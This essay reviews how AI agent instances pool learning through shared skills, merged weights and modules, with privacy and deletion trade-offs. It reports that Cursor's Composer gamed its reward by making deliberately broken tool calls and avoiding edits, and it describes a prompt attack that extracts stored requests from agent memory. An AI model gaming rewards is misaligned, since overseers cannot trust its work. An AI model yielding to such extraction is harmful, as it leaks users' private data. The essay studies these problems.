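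The safety score is also a narrow measure of safety. WildClawBench's safety tasks include resisting malicious instructions and detecting leaks of information, but the edits that SkillClaw accepted in this category mostly told agents what to do when Git, a program for tracking changes to code, refused an upload. There is little reason to think these edits made the agents harder to misuse, though they may have made the agents more reliable.

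Some of the learning may be specific to the benchmark. The evolver drew its lessons from WildClawBench tasks, SkillClaw tested the edits on tasks from the same day, and the next day's users worked on the same benchmark. The skill behind the rise in social interaction is named `03_task6`, apparently after one of the tasks. Knowing where a particular employer keeps its files is useful in real work too, so this isn't necessarily a flaw in the method. But the results don't show how much would carry over to users whose tasks and folders differ.

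The experiment also does not show that pooling helped. All eight users shared one library, and no comparison gave each user a separate library with the same evolver and nightly tests. An agent working for one person could learn from a single bad day to check that files exist. Ma and colleagues argue that one user's sessions rarely contain enough evidence to tell a general improvement from a fix for one odd case. This is plausible, and it is the best reason to pool sessions, but they assumed it without testing it.

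A smaller test gave much larger gains. Ma and colleagues wrote three requests to isolate faults they had already seen in the main experiment, and measured performance before and after one round of revision. The average score rose from 30.4% to 72.5%. Scores rose from 28.3% to 100% for saving a report, from 21.7% to 69.6% for basic extraction of information, and only from 41.1% to 48.0% for working out deadlines. The agent had failed to save reports properly because it didn't know details such as the required location or format, and a skill that supplied them fixed the problem. The test confirms that a written skill can pass on a missing fact, and suggests that it helps less when a task takes judgement. It can't show how often ordinary work fails for lack of such facts, because it used only three requests, all written to isolate known faults.

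The individual examples show what prose can do that would be difficult with a library of program fragments. One user asked how many papers in a selective category at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference, had Shanghai Jiao Tong University or Fudan University as their *first* affiliation. The original agent searched for the universities' names and counted papers even when they came later in the list. The revised skill defines the first affiliation by the first page of the official PDF and includes an instruction to recheck doubtful cases. The original agent's main mistake was misunderstanding the question, and a sentence of explanation is a natural way to correct that.

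### MUSE-Autoskill: tests and memory for each skill

A team at ByteDance has tried to make written skills easier to check and maintain. In *MUSE-Autoskill*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes a skill when it lacks one and can store tests in the skill's folder. If a test fails, the agent has to repair the skill before it enters the library. Each skill also has a memory file where the agent notes faults and quirks it finds while using the skill. In a shared library, the Toronto agent could read a warning from Tokyo before anyone had revised the skill.

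In practice, tests were rare. Of the 50 skill folders the agent created in the main experiment, only 8% contained any, and 90% consisted of a SKILL.md file alone. For the others, the agent relied on weaker signs, such as whether the procedure ran without errors. (The 189 skills that people had written for the same benchmark contained no tests at all.)

Lin and colleagues gave the agent 75 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark for agents that use skills, with GPT-5.5 as the backbone model. The agent turned a session into a usable skill for 47 of them. When it repeated those 47 tasks with its own skills, its score rose from 74.9% to 85.2%, compared with 81.2% when it used skills written by people. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that testing each skill on the task it came from may exaggerate the benefit.

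The scores also imply that learning from one's own successes has a limit. Without skills, the agent averaged 46.95% over all 75 tasks, which is the average it would get by scoring 74.92% on the 47 tasks and zero on the other 28. Its own skills therefore made it better at tasks it could already do some of the time. With skills written by people, it scored about 24% on the 28 tasks. An instance that always fails at a task needs help from a person or from another instance that has succeeded, which supports pooling.

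Lin and colleagues tested whether the skills would help Hermes, a different agent program that also ran on GPT-5.5. On the same 47 tasks, the skills raised Hermes's score from 59.0% to 82.8%, while skills written by people raised it to only 64.3%. This is stronger evidence of transfer than Voyager's four successes, though the test used a single backbone model and the same tasks the skills came from. The benefit also depends heavily on which agent wrote the skills. Those created by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, left Hermes's score over all 75 tasks almost unchanged.

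Skills can also pass on mistakes. In a task controlling a simulated heating system, the MUSE agent succeeded in 80% of runs without a skill and in 20% with one. The skill recorded a way of calibrating the controller that had worked in the original session but was unreliable in later ones. In a shared library, a mistake like this would spread to agents that had been doing well without the skill.

Creating a skill took a median of about 364,000 tokens. Using it reduced the median for a run from 579,000 tokens to 499,000, so by the fifth use a skill has saved more tokens than it took to create. A bookkeeper who does a task twice a year would need more than two years to reach that point, while five bookkeepers sharing the skill would reach it once each had done the task.

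ByteDance already uses parts of the system in products. SkillMarket lets users turn a successful session into a skill, ArkClaw searches for an existing skill before an agent writes a new one, and SkillHub stores and evaluates skills for teams. Lin and colleagues write that an improvement to a shared skill reaches every agent and product that uses it, but they give no figures on how many people use these services or how much the skills help.

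### CoMIC: small models and a cloud critic

Voyager and AutoGPT both ran on GPT-4, and the MUSE agent and Hermes both ran on GPT-5.5, so neither transfer shows that text works across backbone models. *CoMIC* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this. The system is designed for edge servers, computers close to users that respond quickly but can run only small models. Agents on these servers do the tasks, and a larger model in the cloud studies their sessions and sends back advice.

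In CoMIC, each agent divides its task into subgoals and uploads a record of its work on each. The cloud model writes a summary, lessons and suggestions, and rates its confidence between 0 and 1. CoMIC takes 0.1 off the rating if the record is very short and another 0.1 if the cloud model needed a second try with extra context. It keeps lessons from weak agents if the adjusted rating is at least 0.75, and from stronger agents if it is at least 0.60.

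CoMIC then combines lessons from different agents about the same subgoal. To match subgoals, it converts them to a standard form where it can, so that "stack the red block on the blue block" becomes `stack(red, blue)`. The cloud sends the combined advice to agents with a matching subgoal, and they can ignore it if it conflicts with what they observe.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on four sets of planning puzzles and one set of text games. Unlike the SkillClaw experiment, theirs included agents that worked alone. Agents running the small model Mistral-7b completed an average of 3.0% of tasks by themselves and 6.5% with the cloud's help. The whole gain came from one set of puzzles, Blocksworld, where they solved two of ten puzzles with help and none without it. In another set, the success rate fell from 5% to 2.5%, and in the remaining three it didn't change. The cloud also had a more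 capable model, deepseek-chat, and a store of general rules defined in advance, which may have helped the agents more than each other's experience did.

Adding an agent that ran on the stronger GPT-4 Turbo tests sharing more cleanly, because the cloud model and the small agents stayed the same. The small agents' average success rose from 6.5% to 7.5%, and their subgoal completion rose from 16.0% to 17.8%. But they acknowledged only 40% of the advice they received, down from 71% when all the agents were weak. Wang and colleagues explain that advice drawn from the stronger agent was more abstract and harder for the small model to apply. The small agents also planned poorly, so their subgoals often didn't match the ones the cloud had filed its advice under.

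## The case for merging what instances learn into one set of weights

CoMIC's small agents had trouble using a stronger agent's advice, partly because it was too abstract for them. Written advice helps only if one model can put what it knows into words and another can act on those words. Two identical neural networks can skip both steps, because one can copy the changes that training makes to the other's weights and will then behave in the same way.

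Merging would matter most for skills that nobody can write down. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel gives an example in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. A biologist told him that her recent work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. She could probably list a few rules, but an agent that read them would still lack her skill. A network that practised on enough slides could store the skill in its weights, and other copies could then have it without anyone describing it.

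### Hinton on identical copies

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known argument for sharing weights. *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023) compares digital computers with analog ones that would imitate biology and use very little power. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of copies can train on different data and average their weight changes, and each benefits from data it never saw. What an analog computer learns depends on the quirks of its own hardware and disappears when the hardware fails. A younger machine can acquire that knowledge only by imitating the older one's outputs, which Hinton calls "slow and painful".

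CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* quotes Hinton as saying that copies with a trillion connections would exchange about a trillion bits each time they merged what they had learned. By comparison, a SKILL.md file of 5,000 tokens can hold at most about 83,000 bits, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

These figures overstate the advantage, because copies can exchange far more bits than they have learned. If an agent discovers that a bank's export leaves out the invoice number on refunds, training on that session may slightly alter billions of weights, but the discovery fits in a sentence. LoRA's good results with under 1% of a model's parameters also suggest that much of a full weight change is redundant. Weights have a clearer advantage for skills like the biologist's, which no sentence could convey.

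Hinton says this kind of sharing is the reason chatbots like GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. But developers do most of that training before release, on data they have chosen. After release, instances work on whatever customers give them, and often nobody tells them whether they did the job correctly.

### Patel and Sutskever on learning at work

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks that much of an AI system's learning should happen after release. He told Patel in November 2025 that people start out knowing rather little and rely on continual learning, or learning throughout life. He imagines a superintelligent AI as something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who goes out to become a programmer or a doctor. Its deployment would include a period of trial and error.

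Patel suggested that instances of one model could learn different jobs all over the economy and then combine what they have learned. Such a model could eventually do every job, and Patel thinks it would in effect be superintelligent even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever replied that rapid economic growth was likely, but he didn't propose a method for combining what the instances knew.

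Patel's December essay mentions a possible method that he credits to the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Specialised agents would do their jobs and bring what they learned back to a "hive mind model", which would absorb it in batches through distillation, meaning it would be trained to reproduce the agents' behaviour. Distillation is closer to the imitation that Hinton calls slow than to averaging weights, although a digital model can imitate millions of examples without tiring. It also lets the agents' weights differ from those of the central model.

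Patel expects diminishing gains. He thinks the first thousand agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts the millionth would see anything important that all the others had missed. He also argues that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company. An agent that has learned to recognise macrophages in one laboratory's slides may do worse on slides that another laboratory prepares differently. Patel expects AI developers to make early progress on continual learning soon, but thinks human-level learning may take another 5 to 10 years.

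### How federated averaging works

Federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the standard way to combine weights from many devices. A central server sends the current weights to each instance. Each instance trains on its own data and sends its new weights back. The server then averages them, counting each instance in proportion to its share of the data, and sends out the result for another round. If *K* instances return weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ after training on *n*₁ to *n*ₖ examples, and *n* is the total number of examples, the new weights are

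*w*′ = (*n*₁/*n*) *w*₁ + (*n*₂/*n*) *w*₂ + … + (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ

If each instance takes only one step of ordinary gradient descent before the server averages their weights, the result is exactly what the server would get from one step on all their data together, because the gradient for the combined data is the weighted average of the separate gradients. Sending billions of weights after every step uses a lot of bandwidth, so instances usually take many steps between rounds. Each instance's weights then drift towards what suits its own data, and the average may suit the combined data less well.

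The copies also need to start from the same weights. Two networks that trained separately might both have a neuron that responds to decimal commas and another that responds to yen signs, but with their positions swapped. Averaging the networks' weights would produce two neurons that each respond weakly to both.

Even when instances start from the same weights, their users may need opposite changes. For example, the bookkeepers need the exchange rate from the invoice date in Munich and from the payment date in Tokyo. Suppose one weight, *w*, determines which date the agent uses, and the agent uses the invoice date with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(−*w*)). The weight starts at 0, so the agent is equally likely to use either date. Local training moves it to 2 in Munich and −2 in Tokyo.

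| Weights in use | Value of *w* | Right rate in Munich | Right rate in Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each user's own | 2 and −2 | 88% | 88% |
| Average, equal data | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Average, Munich has three times as much data | 1 | 73% | 27% |

If the two instances have equal data, averaging cancels everything they learned. If Munich has three times as much data as Tokyo, averaging leaves Munich's agent worse than it was after local training, and Tokyo's worse than it was before any training. More rounds of averaging can't help, since no value of *w* suits both users.

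The conflict disappears if the network's input shows which rule the user follows. Suppose the network receives an input *x* that is 1 for users who want the invoice date and −1 for users who want the payment date, and the probability depends on *w* times *x*. Local training then moves *w* to 2 in both cities, so the average is also 2, and both users get the right rate 88% of the time. Common weights can therefore serve users with different preferences if each agent records its own user's preference and includes it in the model's input, but not if the difference never appears there.

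### Forgetting and how to limit it

The same weight also shows why networks forget. If one network trains on Munich's invoices until *w* is 2, and then on Tokyo's until it is −2, the later training overwrites what it learned from Munich. With federated averaging, the two cities' updates conflict within a single round instead. A network that learns from many users over several years would face both problems.

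Ge, Li and colleagues (2023) show how severe forgetting can be in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*. They collected 102 image classification tasks, with 5,033 classes and just over 2 million training images. The tasks range from naming types of flower to distinguishing kitchens from petrol stations. They then trained single networks on the tasks one after another, using several published methods to limit forgetting.

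One approach penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a well-known method of this kind, averaged 8.86% accuracy after all 102 tasks. Its accuracy on the flowers fell almost to zero after only ten more tasks. Too many tasks relied on the same weights for the penalties to protect them all.

Replay did better, at 35.32%. It stores some old examples, here ten images per class, and trains the network on them alongside new tasks. Storing more examples helps, but Ge and colleagues estimate that training on all the old data would increase training time more than 5,000-fold. Storing examples is also awkward when they contain private data, such as a customer's invoices.

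The remaining remedy is to give each task its own parameters and leave the rest of the network unchanged. A small set of such parameters is often called an adapter, and LoRA is one method for making them. New tasks can't overwrite old adapters, but the system needs routing, a way to choose the right adapter for each input. SUPSUP, a method of this type that learns which connections to switch on for each task, reached 56.22%, although Ge and colleagues told it which task each image belonged to.

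They also gave this help to the other rival methods that needed it, and two of the rivals used different underlying networks. The exact ranking is therefore less informative than the size of the losses. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* reports that Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a newer method called continual backprop. Even a complete cure would leave the conflict between the Munich and Tokyo users, because both users' data is current and both need the agent today.

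### Sharing separate modules

Ge and colleagues built their own system on separate parameters for each task, which many agents exchange. Every agent starts with the same frozen image-processing network, Chollet's Xception. For each task, an agent trains a new final layer, called a head. It can also train an adjustment for each neuron in the frozen network, which adds about 22,000 numbers to the network's 22.9 million parameters. It then sends the head, any adjustments and some information about the task's images to all the other agents. At the end, all agents have the same collection of heads and can do all 102 tasks.

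When a new image arrives, a router compares it with what the agent knows about each task's images and loads the head for the closest match. Average accuracy was between 67.4% and 72.1%, depending on the version of the system. With 51 agents that each learned two tasks and taught the others, learning was more than 50 times as fast as with a single agent. (Ge and colleagues calculated this from the number of arithmetic operations and an assumed cost of sending data, which came to less than 2 megabytes per task.)

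The agents learned faster by sharing, but each version had the same average accuracy with 51 agents as with one. This is because the heads are separate and don't affect each other. The system avoids interference because it doesn't do the merging that Hinton describes.

In a smaller test, Ge and colleagues did find some benefit from combining knowledge. An agent needed fewer examples to learn a new task when it started with weights borrowed from similar classes instead of random weights. With three training images per class, accuracy rose from 52% to 71% on indoor scenes and from 30% to 43% on types of food, but stayed at 60% on office products. They chose tasks that overlapped, so the results are weak evidence of how often an agent would find something worth borrowing.

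The router also gets worse as the collection grows. In the best version, it chose the right task for 87.1% of images after 102 tasks. For another version, Ge and colleagues fitted a straight line to the decline and concluded that 500 tasks would be realistic, but on that line the router would be only about 35% accurate at 500 tasks. A common store with a million modules would need a much more accurate router.

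DARPA, the US military's research agency, invited research on similar problems in 2021 under the name Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning, or ShELL. Soltoggio and colleagues discussed the subject in a 2024 perspective article on collective AI at the edge, meaning on devices close to users instead of in central data centres. *Policy Search, Retrieval, and Composition via Task Similarity in Collaborative Agentic Systems* (Nath, Peridis and colleagues, 2025) cites both on the open questions of what an agent should acquire from others, from whom, in what form, and how to combine it with what the agent already has.

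MOSAIC is a system in which agents learn to act by trial and error and borrow only from agents with similar tasks. All the agents have the same frozen network. An agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, consists of a mask that switches off some of the network's connections.

To find help, an agent summarises its recent situations, actions and rewards as a list of numbers and sends it to the others. They reply with their own summaries and current scores. The agent requests masks only from those whose tasks look similar enough and whose scores are higher than its own. It combines these with its own mask in a weighted sum, and keeps training both its mask and the weights in the sum.

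The worse an agent is doing, the more weight it initially gives to masks borrowed from other agents. If *r* is the agent's score on a scale from 0 to 1, its own mask starts with a weight of 0.5 + 0.5*r*, and the borrowed masks divide the rest equally. With a score of 0.2 and four borrowed masks, the agent gives its own mask 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. When Nath and colleagues used a fixed half-and-half split instead, performance dropped sharply each time new masks arrived.

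Tests of MOSAIC on three sets of navigation tasks compared agents that shared what they learned with the same agents working alone. On 28 tasks where agents had to find their way through branching paths, total reward was 26.0 with sharing and 9.6 without. Sharing reduced the average number of failed tasks from 18 to 2. The harder tasks were almost impossible to learn from scratch, because an agent acting at random would hardly ever reach a reward. Agents that had solved the easier versions shared what they had learned, which helped the others start earning rewards on the harder ones.

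These tasks suited sharing because they came in four families, each running from easy to hard. On 14 simpler grid puzzles, where agents could learn a lot on their own, sharing raised the final total only from 10.78 to 11.67. But with sharing, agents reached three-quarters of the maximum in 119 rounds of training instead of 291.

On the same puzzles, Nath and colleagues tried four methods that train at least some weights on all the tasks together. All four finished with lower totals, from 0.31 to 8.83, than agents that shared nothing. The best of them reached half the maximum in 24 rounds, compared with MOSAIC's 90, but then levelled off. Nath and colleagues suspect that the tasks interfered with each other. This isn't certain, because the methods differ in other ways too. But interference would produce this pattern, since common features help every task early on and later each task needs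 changes that harm the others.

On the 28 branching tasks, agents also did better when they chose masks by similarity, reaching 26.0 compared with 20.1 when they accepted masks regardless of similarity. Even 20.1 was more than twice what they achieved alone. But the experiments used small networks in simple simulated worlds. Nath and colleagues suggest that LoRA adapters could serve the same purpose as the masks in language models, but they didn't test this.

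### Cursor's model, updated every few hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, already trains Composer, its language model for coding, on its users' work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. RL is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely if it earned a high reward.

Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of Composer. It turns users' reactions into rewards, for example by checking whether they kept an edit. It then adjusts all of the model's weights, tests the new version for serious declines, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so users may get several new versions in a day.

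In this system, the sessions go to Cursor, which runs a single training process, so no instance trains its own weights. Since every instance has the same weights, the effect is close to federated averaging with very frequent rounds, but without the privacy of leaving data on users' machines. Jackson and colleagues keep the cycle short so that the sessions come from the version being trained, or one close to it, because feedback on an older version's behaviour is harder to learn from.

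To measure the effect, Cursor gave different versions to different users and compared the results. For Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, and Cursor reports them about its own product without sample sizes or margins of error. Cursor also didn't compare this model with one that had learned from a single organisation's sessions, so the figures don't show how much each customer gained from the others' sessions.

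Training on users' reactions also taught Composer bad habits. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so a broken call brought no penalty, while a failed attempt earned a low reward. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward.

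Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real users are trying to get work done. This is true of faults that quickly annoy users, but a wrong exchange rate might go unnoticed until an audit, and by then the model would have been updated hundreds more times.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or kinds of work, where coding habits differ from the average. This would help with the Munich and Tokyo problem, but each version would have less data to learn from.

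### What merging gives up

Merged weights are hard to read, attribute or take apart. In the exchange-rate example, Munich moved *w* to 2 and Tokyo moved it to −2, and the merged value was 1 because Munich had three times as much data. It would also have been 1 if both users had moved *w* to 1. The average alone doesn't show who contributed what, or whether they disagreed.

A server that kept every instance's weights could recompute the average without Tokyo's and get 2, but only until the next round. In that round, every instance starts training from the merged weights, so Tokyo's influence enters the changes that the other instances send back. To remove it exactly, the server would have to repeat all the training since Tokyo first took part, so deleting a user's influence is far harder than deleting a file.

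Inspecting the training data won't always show what a merged model has learned, because a model can pick up traits from another model's outputs that no person would notice in them. A company can test a merged model for particular faults, as Cursor does before each release, but only for faults someone has already thought of.

Separate modules avoid some of these problems. Each head that Ge and colleagues' agents exchanged came from a known agent and task, and an administrator could delete it without affecting the rest. MOSAIC's masks can also be traced to their sources, but only until the borrowing agent folds them into its own, which it does before accepting new ones. Like the small sets of extra weights in Li's comparison, heads and masks need a compatible base model, and people have to test them to find out what they contain.

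## The case for keeping what each instance learns separate

Shared programs, written skills and merged weights all pass on something from one user's work to other users. This may reveal things a company wants to hide from its competitors. It may also reduce diversity, because agents that all learn from each other may settle on the same method before any of them has found a better one.

### What a rule can reveal

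Suppose the Munich bookkeeper works for a bicycle maker. The company's supplier of carbon frames lets it deduct 7% from any invoice it pays within ten days, but lets most other customers deduct only 2%. The agent notices that payments to this supplier are always 7% below the invoice, works out why, and saves a rule to treat an invoice for carbon frames as paid if the payment arrives within ten days and is 7% short.

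The rule contains no names, but if the Chicago bookkeeper works for a rival bicycle maker, her agent may retrieve it when reconciling her own frame invoices. Few factories make carbon frames, so she can guess which supplier gives someone 7% and ask for the same terms. The Munich company would then lose an advantage, and the supplier would lose money even though it never used the library.

*Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) deals with the same problem in requests sent to language models. It uses a measure called *k*-anonymity, where *k* is the number of people a description could fit. Removing names can leave *k* fairly low, because the remaining details together may fit only a few people. In the example, the product and the size of the discount narrow down the company in the same way.

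A more general entry would take the discount and the deadline as settings and reveal only that some suppliers reward early payment, which every bookkeeper knows. Abstraction alone therefore removes many secrets, but some can remain in an entry's default values, examples and tests. MUSE-Autoskill, for instance, can store tests and notes in a skill's folder, and a test made from real Munich invoices would reveal the terms even if the routine didn't.

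Some entries are also useful only if they are specific. "This bank leaves out the invoice number on refunds" and "this supplier gives 7% for early payment" are both facts about an outside company. It takes some knowledge of the business to see that only the second is a secret.

### How much an outsider can extract

Sharing raw records is riskier than sharing abstractions. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) describes attacks on two GPT-4o agents, one that answered questions about hospital records and one for online shopping. Each had a store of 200 past requests. For every new request, the hospital agent retrieved the four most similar ones as examples to follow, and the shopping agent retrieved three.

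The attacker could only send prompts. In a typical one, the attacker claimed to have lost the earlier examples and asked the agent to output them in a way that suited its normal work, such as typing them into the shop's search box. Thirty of these prompts extracted 50 of the 200 stored requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent. The shopping agent revealed only 6 when the prompts didn't specify where to put the output. The hospital agent normally searched for stored requests with similar spelling, and a version that compared meanings instead revealed only 20.

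GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may refuse such requests more often. A library of general entries would also contain much less private information than a store of users' own words. But the system still has to handle raw sessions while it writes and tests the entries. SkillClaw's nightly tests, for example, could put one company's task on another company's computer.

### Private by default

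Some products avoid the problem by separating users' memories. ClickHouse, a database company, keeps each user's agent memory private from other users' agents. A small agent reads recent messages and saves details such as a user's preferred date format or the month their financial year ends. Users can edit or delete these entries, or switch memory off. Few of the entries would help other users, so keeping them private loses little. ClickHouse advises users to put large reference material in a skill or in the agent's instructions instead of in memory.

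Cloudflare's *Agent Memory* stores memories in isolated profiles, and the customer chooses whether a profile belongs to one user, one agent, a team or a whole organisation. A team profile allows pooled learning on a small scale. The bicycle maker's bookkeepers could share the 7% rule without anyone outside the company seeing it, though they probably all know it already. This is a sensible compromise for a large company, but a company with one bookkeeper would gain nothing from it.

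Isolation alone doesn't make memory safe. Agents often include remembered details when they call outside tools, and *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) shows that a malicious tool can use this to collect a user's private memories.

### Requiring support from several users

A service that pools learning could admit an entry only if the sessions of at least *k* unrelated users support it. With *k* = 5, the service would exclude the 7% rule as long as only one company had those terms, but would soon admit the date routine. It would have to count companies instead of accounts, because otherwise five bookkeepers at the bicycle maker would be enough to admit the company's secret.

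This rule protects contributors better than it protects third parties. If the supplier gives a 7% discount to its five best customers, the entry passes the threshold and all the other customers can find out about it.

A rival could also use the threshold to test a guess. She could open four accounts under false company names and run sessions in which the 7% rule applies. If the rule then appeared in the library, she would know that at least one real customer has those terms.

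The threshold also excludes some harmless, useful entries. Suppose 1,000 companies use the service, and each year one company in 500 meets a particular fault in a bank's export. On average, two companies a year will meet the fault, and the chance that five or more do is about 5%. With 100,000 companies, about 200 a year would meet it, and the entry would qualify after about nine days. A threshold therefore does little harm to a large service, but it can deprive a small one of entries for problems that each user rarely meets, which are the entries that most justify pooling.

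### Adding noise

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits what the rival can learn from her false accounts. It requires the library's contents to be nearly as likely without any one user's data as with it. Let *D* be the data from all users and *D*′ the same data without one of them. A procedure *M*, which must involve some randomness, is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *O* of possible outcomes,

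P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *O*) + *δ*

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. If *ε* is 1, taking part can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance, *δ*. The library needs this allowance because an entry that only one user supports could not appear without that user, so any chance of publishing it would break a guarantee with *δ* = 0.

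To meet the condition, a service can add random noise to the number of users who support an entry and publish the entry only if the noisy count passes a threshold. If each user can support only one entry, the service can draw the noise from a Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and makes large values rare, with a scale of 1/*ε*. The threshold must be high enough that noise lifts a true count of 1 above it with probability at most *δ*. This gives a threshold of 1 + ln(1/(2*δ*))/*ε*, or about 14.1 if *ε* is 1 and *δ* is one in a million.

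| Users who support the entry | Plain threshold of 5 | Chance of admission with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Rejected | 0.0007% |
| 5 | Admitted | 0.005% |
| 10 | Admitted | 0.8% |
| 15 | Admitted | 79% |
| 20 | Admitted | 99.9% |

A routine that only the Munich, Chicago and Tokyo bookkeepers needed would almost never enter the library. If each user can support up to ten entries, the noise has to be ten times as large to give the same guarantee, and the threshold rises to about 155 users. This would make little difference to a service with millions of users, but a service with a few hundred would have an almost empty library.

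Adding noise to the count doesn't protect the text of the entry either. A language model that writes a skill from 20 sessions may copy a figure from one of them. For the guarantee to cover the whole library, the writing step would also have to limit how much any single user can influence the text. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that existing defences for agents' memory mostly rely on filtering, cleaning up stored text and restricting access, and offer no formal guarantee against leaks as information passes from agent to agent.

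### Keeping the details local

A system could instead share the lesson and leave the details with the user. In the example, the Munich agent would keep the 7% to itself and contribute a routine that takes the discount as a setting. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) presents ShareMem, a system that separates reusable experience from each user's preferences. The paper still recommends that real deployments require consent and safeguards against unintended sharing.

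In *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) similarly propose that each AI tutor keep the details about its own student to itself and add only general teaching lessons and improved skills to a common store.

This is the most promising reply to the confidentiality argument, because a lesson one user discovered can still reach everyone. It depends entirely on how well the software separates lessons from details.

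*Who Remembers What?* (2026) sets out a way to test this. Each simulated user has nine pieces of personal information that are always private, plus other facts whose privacy depends on real people's survey answers, so the same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another. The facts are in files with ordinary names, such as a half-completed loan application called `form.txt`, where an agent may find them while working on something else. The test records whether the agent opened the file, and whether the facts then appeared in the session record, the user's own memory or another user's memory.

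A test like this should catch an agent that passes on an account number. It would be less likely to catch one that passes on the 7% rule, because the agent worked out the discount by comparing invoices with payments, and it may not be written in any file in Munich.

### Deleting a contribution

Suppose the Munich company leaves the service and asks to have everything it contributed deleted. The service can easily delete the stored sessions, but it also has to find every entry they influenced, which it can do only if it recorded which sessions each entry came from. If an entry contains something from Munich, the service has to rewrite it using the other companies' sessions. It can do that only if it kept those sessions, so a service that protects its users by discarding sessions quickly may be unable to remove one user's influence later.

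By the time a routine is deleted from a shared library, other entries may call it, and other users' agents may have copied parts of it into their private memories. *AfterDeleteBench*, cited in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* (2026), audits what information remains in agents after a deletion.

What the service has to remove depends on what the entry still reveals. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but it doesn't cover information that nobody can link to a person any more. If the routine has a setting for the date of the exchange rate because of the Tokyo session, the setting reveals nothing about Tokyo, and removing it would break the routine for others. The bicycle maker's discount is a fact about a company, so contracts and trade secret law are more likely to matter than data protection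 law.

Deleting an entry can even reveal who supported it. If an entry disappears the day after the Munich company leaves, an observer who knows about the threshold of five can infer that the company was one of its five supporters. Differential privacy reduces this risk too, because the library would probably have looked much the same if the company had never taken part.

### When less contact helps a group

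Even if nobody had any secrets, keeping instances apart might help them find better methods. Suppose agents can match payments either by invoice number or by amount and date. Matching by invoice number works for 90% of payments and could be improved to 92%. Matching by amount and date works for only 85% but could be improved to 98%. If every agent sees every other agent's results, they will all switch to invoice numbers at once, and nobody will improve the other method. If results spread slowly, some agents may keep working on amounts and dates long enough to do better than the rest.

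In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman used a computer simulation of agents searching for solutions to a complex problem. According to the summary in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), they argued that networks with fewer connections preserve variety and can therefore do better on such problems.

A group can also abandon the better option because of bad luck. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, gives the example of four medical researchers who can use an old treatment or a new one. They initially put the probability that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but each trial has a 40% chance of suggesting that it's worse, so there's a 16% chance (0.4 × 0.4) that both trials mislead.

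If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. None of them then prefers the new treatment, so they stop trying it and get no more evidence that could correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 56% and kept trying the treatment.

Zollman then simulated larger groups. In a cycle, where each researcher hears from only two neighbours, the group chose the better option more often than in a complete network, where everyone hears from everyone, but it took much longer. He also tried every possible network of six researchers and found the same trade-off between speed and reliability.

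SkillClaw resembles the complete network because all its users share one set of skills. If a better version of a skill loses one night's comparison by chance, no user's agent will use it the next day, so ordinary use will provide no new evidence about it.

### When the effect disappears

Zollman's result depends on conditions that may not hold for a large library. His simulated researchers compared an option that succeeds 50% of the time with one that succeeds 50.1% of the time, in batches of 1,000 trials. The success rate in a batch that size typically differs from the true rate by about 1.6 percentage points, or 16 times the difference the researchers were trying to detect.

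*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other values. With ten researchers, the cycle's advantage was less than 2 percentage points when the better option succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5% and above. Larger groups also gained less from isolation, even with the original 50.1%. With 100 researchers, the complete network found the better option in 99.12% of runs and the cycle in 100%, but the complete network took an average of 20 rounds and the cycle 1,977.

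A library used by thousands of instances will usually have plenty of evidence about common tasks, so slowing communication between them would help very little. Sharing is riskier for rare tasks, where the method every instance uses may depend on only a few sessions.

Even then, there are better remedies than reducing communication. Rosenstock and colleagues recommend requiring more evidence before a group settles a question, or having some members keep testing the option that looks worse. In a related model, dense networks did better than sparse ones if each member tried the other option at random often enough. A library could keep testing alternatives by giving a small share of instances a rival version of a skill and recording how well it works.

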